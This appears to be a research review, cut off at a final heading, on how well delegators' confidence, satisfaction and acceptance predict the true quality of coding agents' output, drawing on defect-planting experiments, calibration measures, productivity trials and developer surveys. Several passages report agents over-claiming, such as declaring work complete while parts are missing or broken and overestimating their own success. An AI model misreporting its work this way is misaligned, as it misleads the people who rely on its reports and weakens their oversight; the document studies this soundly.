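# How well delegators' impressions of AI agents' work predict its real quality

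## What does it mean for an impression to predict the quality of an agent's work?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished code with little step-by-step direction. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. The delegator is the person who gives the agent a task and decides whether to accept the result. Some delegators are professional programmers who read the code the agent returns. Others describe the software they want and judge the result by running it, reading little or none of the code. This is called vibe coding, a term Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe studied it in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), using 101 blog posts, articles and forum threads.

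*SWE-chat* (2026) collected working sessions from real users, in which agents wrote more than half of the code that ended up in the users' projects. The agents rarely signalled doubt, and errors usually surfaced only when users looked for them. Delegators therefore rely heavily on their impressions, meaning their own judgements of the work, whether they state them or show them by accepting it. Code is well suited to testing how reliable these impressions are, because researchers can measure its quality without asking anyone's opinion.

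Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks an agent for a booking site. Half an hour later the agent delivers a page with a calendar and reports in its closing summary that everything works. She books a test appointment from her phone, gets the confirmation email, likes how the page looks and publishes it.

She has seen the pages, one successful booking and the summary. She does not know what happens when two customers click the same slot in the same second, whether changing a digit in the web address brings up a stranger's phone number, or whether adding a second mechanic next spring will take ten minutes or a rewrite. A silent defect is a fault of this sort that gives no visible sign and passes the checks the delegator sees. If the site does double-book, the agent's summary was an over-claim, a statement that work is complete or correct when it is not. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025)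 calls such software "demo-complete" while still "engineering-incomplete".

The site may be sound, but her trial would have gone the same way if it were not. An impression predicts quality only to the extent that worse work would have produced a different impression.

### Measuring the work

arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a guide to the international standard, lists nine characteristics of software quality. Most research on agents concerns correctness, security and maintainability.

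Correctness is closest to what the standard calls functional suitability, the degree to which a product meets "stated and implied needs". Avoiding double bookings is an implied need, since the shop owner never thought to forbid them. Researchers usually measure correctness with hidden tests, automated tests that they run afterwards and that neither the agent nor the delegator sees. These tests are a good but imperfect measure. Many come from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging them into a project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can be too strict, because their writers wanted to validate one particular change, not every valid solution.

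Tests can also be too lenient, so some studies use expert review. METR, an evaluation organisation, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge agents' pull requests that had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Maintainers can also reject code for reasons other than its being incorrect.

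Security is measured by an audit, in which an auditor looks for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. A security smell is weaker evidence, because it is a code pattern that is often linked to vulnerabilities but has not been shown to be exploitable in the case at hand. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) shows how much work it takes to tell the two apart. The researchers drew 200 applications at random from 984 that were live on the web. They audited each one with two AI agent frameworks, using two procedures per framework, which gave four reports per application. They then discarded candidate vulnerabilities that had no valid route of attack. Two of the researchers with security expertise independently checked every remaining candidate by reading the source code and visiting the live site. Even an audit this careful gives only a minimum count,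 because it leaves out any flaw that no auditor thought of.

Maintainability is how easily someone can later understand, correct and extend the code. Static metrics estimate it from properties of the existing code, such as length or repetition. A more direct test is to make a later change and see how well it works. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) splits programming tasks into two steps, the second of which depends on the first, and compares how well an agent completes the second step on top of agent-written and human-written code. Static metrics generally failed to explain the differences. Maintainability is also harder to separate from correctness than it looks. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) traces the difficulty of building on agent code to test failures carried over into the later change, so part of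 what feels like poor maintainability may be an old, unnoticed error.

### Four kinds of impression

Satisfaction is how pleased the delegator is with the result, or with the experience of getting it. Confidence is how likely she thinks it is that the work is right. Perceived thoroughness is how carefully she believes she checked the work. Acceptance is the act of merging the work, publishing it or moving on to the next thing.

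Satisfaction, confidence and acceptance are different, though people often treat them as one thing. In the accounts that Fawzy and colleagues gathered, vibe coders often described instant success and flow, yet most of them regarded the code as fast but flawed. They were satisfied without having much confidence in the code. Acceptance doesn't require confidence either, because a delegator may knowingly accept doubtful work when little depends on it.

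*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these separately in one experiment. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent delivered a silent defect that the researchers had planted. After every task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all requirements and how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's suggestions. The researchers separately logged what participants did to check the work and whether they fixed the defect. Participants' confidence stayed high when they missed defects.

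*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) scores stated and shown impressions separately. Participants rate how likely it is that their partner picked the right piece, and say whether they would accept the pick, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The study measures how well the ratings distinguish right picks from wrong ones, and does the same for the actions. The two scores can differ because someone can doubt a result and still accept it, and the decision to accept is what affects the customers of a booking site.

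### Calibration and discrimination

An impression can predict quality in two senses, calibration and discrimination. A delegator is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so about 80% of the jobs she rates 80% likely to be right are right. Discrimination is how much higher her confidence is for good work than for bad.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out standard formulas for calibration and discrimination, applied to agents' confidence in their own work. The calibration formula groups jobs by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The discrimination formula pairs every good job with every bad job and calculates the share of pairs in which the good job got the higher rating. Pure guessing scores 0.5.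 *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses a simpler measure of discrimination, which is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each delegate ten jobs, and each gets back seven sound results and three defective ones.

| | Confidence in each of the 7 sound jobs | Confidence in each of the 3 defective jobs | Average confidence | Actual success rate |
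|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ben | 95% | 85% | 92% | 70% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Her ratings are accurate about the agent in general but useless for deciding which job to send back. Ben is badly overconfident, but his ratings separate the good jobs from the defective ones perfectly, and he would catch all three defects if he sent back everything he rated below 90%. (*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) includes a similar invented case, in which a person gets 60% of answers right and gives 90% confidence to her correct answers and 80% to her errors.) The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination, so it can hide this difference. It is 0.21 for Ana and 0.22 for Ben.

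Discrimination matters more than calibration to someone deciding what to accept. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same point about confidence scores that a model reports: poor calibration leads the user to misread the score, but a score with zero sensitivity, another name for discrimination, contains no information about whether the model is right. Ben could learn to subtract some points from his ratings, but no such correction would help Ana. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a lack of discrimination in some datasets, where an AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones, but on one of their two benchmarks discrimination had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

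Discrimination depends on the task as well as the person, so comparisons between studies need caution. Fleming and Lau explain that the same person will seem better at telling right answers from wrong ones on easy material than on hard material.

A high average satisfaction score, the figure that surveys most often report, measures neither calibration nor discrimination. Checking calibration requires a success rate to compare the score with and a scale on which the comparison makes sense, and 4.5 out of 5 is not a probability. Checking discrimination requires separate ratings for good and bad work. If the ten jobs in the earlier example average 4.5, the delegator may have given 4.5 to every job, in which case her ratings can't separate sound work from defective work. She may instead have given 5 to the sound jobs and about 3.3 to the defective ones, which would make her ratings useful. Or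 she may have rated the defective work higher, giving it 5 and the sound jobs about 4.3.

### How much bad work gets through

Acceptance is a yes or a no, so its predictive value comes down to a short calculation. Let *d* be the defect rate, the share of the agent's work that is defective before anyone looks. Let *c* be the share of defective work that the delegator rejects, and *f* the share of good work that she wrongly rejects. Then:

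share of accepted work that is defective = *d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the defective work she accepts, and the denominator is all the work she accepts. If *d* = 0.30, *c* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, then 300 of every 1,000 jobs are defective, and she rejects 120 of those and accepts 180. Of the 700 good jobs, she wrongly rejects 35 and accepts 665. Her review therefore lowers the defective share only from 30% to about 21% (180 of the 845 jobs she accepts).

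A *c* of 0.40 is close to the rate observed for silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants resolved 28 of 71, or 39%, though the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. They did far better with defects that made a visible check fail, so a delegator's overall *c* depends on the mix of faults she faces, as well as on her effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the chance of catching an error as increasing with the effort a worker puts into checking, and shows that a small change in ability can make a worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's output to not checking it.

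Raising *c* reduces the defective share much more than lowering *f* does. With *c* at 0.80, the share falls to about 8%, whereas eliminating wrongful rejections with *c* still at 0.40 lowers it by less than one percentage point. If *c* equals *f*, she rejects good and bad work equally often, so her rejections give her no information about quality and the formula gives exactly *d*.

The arithmetic is the same as in medical screening, with rejection in place of a positive test. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to derive the corresponding formula for patients who test positive. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* stresses that a test's accuracy can stay fixed while the meaning of its result changes with how common the disease is. The same applies to a delegator's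 checks. If the same delegator has a better agent, with *d* at 0.10, only about 7% of what she accepts is defective, although she checks no better than before. A run of good outcomes may therefore reflect the agent's quality far more than her judgement.

### Credence goods

Delegating work to a coding agent resembles buying a credence good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced that term for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Economists already distinguished search goods such as clothes, which people inspect before buying, from experience goods such as wine, which they judge by consuming. Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that after a repair the customer can observe only whether the problem still exists.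 The customer may also wrongly think for a while that the problem is fixed. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a mechanic who replaces only the gasket on a broken cooler, which may then hold for some days before it leaks again.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) count "the provision of software programs" among their prime examples of credence goods. They note that economists use the term in two senses. In the sense they adopt, buyers do not know what they need but do observe the benefit they get. In the other sense, a good has qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a tin of tuna came from a dolphin-friendly boat. The buyer then knows what she wants but observes neither what she got nor what it was worth to her.

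Security fits the tuna case closely. A booking site that exposes its customer list looks the same to the owner as one that protects it, and may still look the same after a theft, since a thief who copies a database leaves the original in place. The owner does eventually learn something about maintainability, when she asks for a change and it goes badly. But she has no second site to compare with, so she can't tell whether the change was hard or the old code was poor. Visible function is much closer to wine, because she can click through a booking and see whether it works. The exception is how the site handles rarer cases, such as two customers trying to book the same slot, which she can't see any more than she can see its security.

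The economic literature is mostly about fraud by sellers who know more than their customers. An agent may know no more about a defect than the owner does, but the owner has the same trouble judging quality as those customers. One old remedy was independent inspection. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) recalls that homeowners could not tell safe electrical wiring from a fire hazard inside a wall, and that insurers refused to cover buildings full of untested installations. In 1894 the insurers set up their own laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, and buyers could go by its mark. This remedy is harder to apply to coding agents, because a toaster design keeps its certificate while an agent writes new code for every customer.

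## Are people more confident when the agent's work is correct?

In experiments that compare people's confidence with the true quality of the work, people are at most slightly more confident when the work is correct. Their confidence does fall when they notice a fault, so the problem is mainly the faults they miss. The closest test for coding agents is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who planted the defects themselves and so knew which finished jobs were correct.

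### Confidence in work that still has a defect

The agent wrote six short Python functions for each participant. Two were correct, two had a silent defect and two had an error that made a supplied check fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a function only once it passed the supplied checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

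Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they left in place (79%), they rated their confidence in the function at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average ratings were:

| | Defect repaired | Defect still there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of three tasks | 4.30 | 4.12 | 0.18 |
| Second round of three tasks | 4.22 | 3.94 | 0.28 |

Across both rounds, confidence averaged about 4.25 out of 5 for correct work and 4.05 for defective work. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this small gap, because the defect that participants found most often was in the task with the highest confidence ratings. The ratings were therefore of little use for telling correct work from defective work. They can't measure calibration exactly, but participants were overconfident on any reasonable reading of the scale, since their ratings averaged more than 4 while 61% of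 their work was defective.

Someone who repairs a defect has just learned that the agent makes mistakes, which may lower her confidence in the finished function. Comparing repaired with unrepaired work is therefore not quite the same as comparing jobs the agent got right with jobs it got wrong.

### Where the checking failed

Most participants tried to check. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs of the silent-defect tasks to count how many reached each stage on the way to a repair.

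| Stage reached | All 71 tasks | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Participant repaired it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop is between the first and second rows. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic. Participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they tested for a plausible problem but not the actual defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread that output.

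The billing task shows why a generic check fails. The function had to add up what each gym member owed by counting approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds as well. If a member is charged 50 and later refunded 50, the total should be zero, but the defective version returns 50. It still passes tests that use only approved and cancelled charges, because it handles both correctly. Finding the fault requires a test that includes a refund or a careful reading of the code.

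Participants therefore have to think of refunds before they can test for them. In a task about merging labels, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and saw the function fail. Another said that when the test cases and the supplied checks had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

### What did track detection

Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants caught a silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have found the missed defects. Participants who caught the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they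 were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether participants had caught the defect.

Participants also rated themselves more thorough when they caught a silent defect (4.14 on average) than when they missed one (3.49). Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones, so a rating is informative only when compared with that person's usual rating. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may also have made them feel thorough.

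More skilled programmers also resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but the trend was statistically significant. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

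*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) also found that people with more programming experience generally got more tasks right and seemed to gain more from using an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people could judge at least one thing about their code fairly accurately, which was how well they understood it.

### Judging correct and incorrect work side by side

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) directly compared people's confidence when AI output was correct and when it was incorrect. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition on a function's result and raises an error if the condition is false. Eighty-six Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each saw ten short functions, each paired with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion was right. The researchers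 balanced correct and incorrect assertions.

The programmers judged 73.9% of the correct assertions to be correct and 49.0% of the incorrect ones to be incorrect. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates from the first list. About 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it, while only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it.

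Programmers accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones, so their verdicts contained some information, but their confidence did not help to tell which verdicts to rely on. Suppose a delegator judged an agent's work with the same accuracy, and 30% of the work was defective. She would reject 49% of the bad work and 26% of the good, and by the formula given earlier, about 23% of what she accepted would still be defective.

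Two other results may help explain the confidence. Programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123. When the assertion came with a plain-language explanation that left out one of the assertion's conditions, confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 without an explanation, but accuracy was no higher. Kaufman and Murali found no effect of programming experience, whereas the agent experiment did. Their task was narrower, though, because participants were given the exact claim to judge and didn't have to work out what to test.

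A similar imbalance appears outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology firm judged answers from an agent that searches the web. They recognised between 83% and 100% of the right answers but only between 39% and 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure had looked reasonable. In a further test with twelve people, a new interface helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer with the new interface than with the old one. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the direction of the results matches the larger study of assertions.

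By contrast, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes a 25-minute programming exercise in which average impressions did match the order of results. The 62 participants with AI assistants completed more of the work than the 14 without, and also rated their own performance higher. But only ten of the 76 participants, all of them with AI, got everything right, and the difference between the groups' averages doesn't show that individuals could tell whether their own work was good.

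*CoworkerBench* (2026) studied that individual ability in simulated office work, which people did partly with an AI assistant and partly without one. The scores people gave their own workdays were unrelated to their real scores (a rank correlation of 0.01) and were 27 points too high on average. They had done at least part of the work themselves, so delegation cannot be the only cause of poor self-assessment.

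### Earlier studies of security

Concern that AI help inflates confidence goes back to the first code assistants, which suggested pieces of code for the user to assemble. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of the participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. This group produced secure solutions less often than the other 14 participants on four of the five tasks, yet on all five they were, on average, more confident that their solutions were secure.

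In a task about restricting access to files, participants with insecure solutions also trusted the assistant more. They rated their trust in its security at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among those with secure solutions, though only about four people had a secure solution. The evidence that participants with the assistant wrote less secure code is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the difference between participants with and without the assistant fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

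*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) was more reassuring about the code. The researchers gave 58 students up to two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with automatic suggestions from a Codex model. In code that compiled, they could rule out that the suggestions increased severe weaknesses per line by more than 10%. Students with suggestions typed 60% of their code themselves, and that code accounted for a similar share of their security bugs (63%).

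The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear difference in security on their one C task. They found larger differences on tasks such as encryption, where a user can get working code from an assistant without knowing what makes it safe. The shopping-list experiment compared only the code, so it does not test their finding about what users believed.

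In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professional developers each complete one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. The developers were told beforehand that their code would be checked for security. No working solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. After each task, the developers rated whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Only 11 ratings expressed disagreement, three after work with Copilot and eight after work without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Developers were thus overconfident about security in both conditions. Because there were no fully secure solutions to compare with, the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more confident in secure code.

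### What the confidence rests on

If confidence doesn't depend much on the quality of the work, it may depend on the delegator's general opinion of the tool and of herself. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts in which scientists described a recent task they had given to an AI tool and how they had judged the result. The scientists' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable association with the checks they described. It was higher when they were more confident in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. O'Brien and colleagues did not know which results were correct, so they could not measure how often confidence was misplaced.

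Confidence also depends on whether people notice a flaw. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect and nearly all the rest as having minor flaws. The same student was 0.43 points less confident, on a five-point scale, when she saw a flaw. This drop is larger than the confidence gap between repaired and unrepaired defects in the agent experiment, where participants who missed a defect had usually seen nothing wrong. These results suggest that people's confidence starts from the tool's reputation and falls when they notice something wrong, so a defect they miss does not lower it. Asking the agent how sure it is does not solve the problem, because *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents also overestimate their own success.

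People's estimates of a tool's accuracy improve with experience, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. As participants saw how the AI performed, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence called for lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would lower it to about 70%.

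Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one kind of task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Similarly, someone who has watched an agent build attractive pages may expect too much of its handling of payments. Participants in this experiment received feedback, but in ordinary use a delegator who misses a silent defect counts the job as a success, and her opinion of the agent rises even though the work was wrong.

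Feedback did seem to help in the agent experiment. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects participants repaired rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the evidence better. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Every participant received the feedback, so practice might explain part of the improvement.

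A visible failure had a shorter effect, if any. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the supplied checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The pattern would fit the account of one interviewee, who said she checked the AI's work at first and stopped once she knew it was "doing a good job".

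### Do these results apply to ordinary use?

The detection rate in the agent experiment depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

| Task | Planted defect | Repaired | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
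| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall rate of 39% might have been 20% or 60% with six different defects, so it isn't a general rate for human oversight. The finding about confidence depends less on which defects were chosen. Participants were as confident about the class times, where one person in twelve repaired the defect, as about tasks where several did. Their average confidence was lowest for the labels, where half of them repaired the defect.

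Planted defects may also differ from the mistakes agents really make, but people also missed many errors in real model output, both in the assertions used by Kaufman and Murali and in the answers used by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In a survey of AI users, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This confirms that people miss defects outside the laboratory, but not how often, because someone who had missed one bug in hundreds of jobs would also have answered yes.

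The frequency of faults is a bigger difference from ordinary use. Four of the six functions each participant received were faulty, probably far more than a current agent would get wrong in tasks this small. Participants therefore had good reason to be on guard. A delegator with a more reliable agent would receive fewer faults but might well catch a smaller share of them.

It is harder to tell whether the short tasks make confidence look more or less reliable than it is in real work. A participant could read a single function in a few minutes, with its requirements beside it, whereas a real application may have thousands of lines and requirements that nobody wrote down. But the owner of a real application uses it for months and will discover some defects that the first inspection missed. The experiments measure confidence at the moment of acceptance, so they do not show how quickly later use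 would correct it.

A more serious objection is that the stakes were low. One participant said she would have checked more if the task had mattered, and in interviews before the experiment, people said they decided how closely to check based on what was at risk. Low stakes could well explain why participants put in little effort. They explain participants' confidence less well, because someone who knowingly skips the checking has good reason to give a low rating, and participants mostly gave a 4 or a 5.

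Raising the stakes a little has not solved the problem either. The professional developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study knew they would be evaluated on security. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, warned ten marketing and sales professionals on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best performers a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. However, none of these people stood to lose money or customers through a mistake, so the experiments do not show how carefully they would have checked with that at risk.

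## What do reports of satisfaction and time saved tell us?

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about delegators comes from surveys. Researchers usually ask whether people like using an AI tool and how much time it saves them, but seldom ask how likely a particular piece of work is to be right. The survey answers show fairly reliably that people find agents easy and pleasant to use, but they are a poor guide to how much time agents save and reveal little about faults nobody has noticed.

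### Remembered time and measured time

Time should be easy to report, because people don't need to read code to know how long a job took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR that tested this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

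Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means a forecast of 76 minutes, a later estimate of 80 minutes and an actual time of 119 minutes.

The developers could have timed their work with AI, but every report of time saved also depends on how long the same task would have taken without it, which they could not observe. A claim that AI has improved one's code has the same weakness.

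The trial measured time but not quality. If some developers used AI to write more tests or fuller documentation, the extra time may have improved their work in ways the 19% slowdown doesn't reflect. The tools also date from February to June 2025, so the result is almost no evidence of how fast developers work with agents now. The gap between how fast developers thought they worked and their measured speed is more likely to last, though this finding also comes from only 16 people.

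METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) published these figures in February with a warning that they were unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The refusals and the withheld tasks both removed cases where AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150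 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and probably by more than the raw figures showed, but that the data were only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The refusals are good evidence that developers value the tools, but not evidence about the quality of the code, because developers may dread working without AI simply because it is tedious. Some participants said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. If so, the experiment compared the time taken to produce work of different quality.

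METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about the value of the work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. One asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. Value can rise less than speed because people start doing less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI but that the project hardly needed.

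METR gave several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group, although their tasks may also have been different. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Respondents also put their gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although developers in the trial were working more slowly with AI that month. Both results could be right, because the survey measured value rather than time and covered different people and tasks, but the survey can't show whether they are.

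### Lighter work and harder supervision

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked current users of coding agents more detailed questions. They ran the survey in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast and otherwise doubtful ones.

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reduce their workload | 83% |
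| Agents are worth their cost | 76% |
| Agents make coding more enjoyable | 72% |
| Over time, code has become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain | 65% |
| At least five of ten supervision activities are very or extremely demanding | 63% |
| They sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| They often see agents claim completion while parts are missing or broken | 41% |

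The favourable and unfavourable answers often came from the same people. Half of all respondents said their workload was lighter but supervising agents was demanding, most often when they had to understand and review code they had not written. About a quarter agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Averaging these answers into a single satisfaction score would hide such mixed feelings.

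The approvals matter most for judging how well impressions predict quality. When a developer approves code because rewriting it would take too long, her approval is weak evidence that the code is right. She may know this, but someone who later sees only the merged code doesn't know why she approved it.

About half the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Many of these careful reviewers were less careful when agents asked permission to take actions, such as running a command or reading a file. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

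Problems that developers noticed did affect their opinions. Those who more often received plausible but incorrect output were less inclined to think agents were worth the money (rank correlation −0.26). Wu and colleagues found similar associations for 11 of the 12 agent problems they asked about. This fits an earlier experiment in which students became less confident when they saw a flaw. But the survey covers only the problems that developers recognised, and it relies on their memory of how often those occurred.

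Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is far larger, with 30,903 responses, of which about 14,300 covered trust in AI. It found that 62% of respondents viewed using AI tools favourably, but few trusted the output unconditionally:

| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
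| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow presents this as a leap in trust, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to more than 87%. Its announcement the year before, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), reported the opposite trend. The 87% includes everyone who chose a conditional answer, even those who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, so much of the rise may come from the choices the survey offered.

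The most popular answer, trusting what one can easily verify, is sensible for visible faults. It protects less well against silent defects, because people can wrongly believe they have verified something. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues usually did some checking of their own and still missed most of the silent defects.

### Satisfaction set against the work itself

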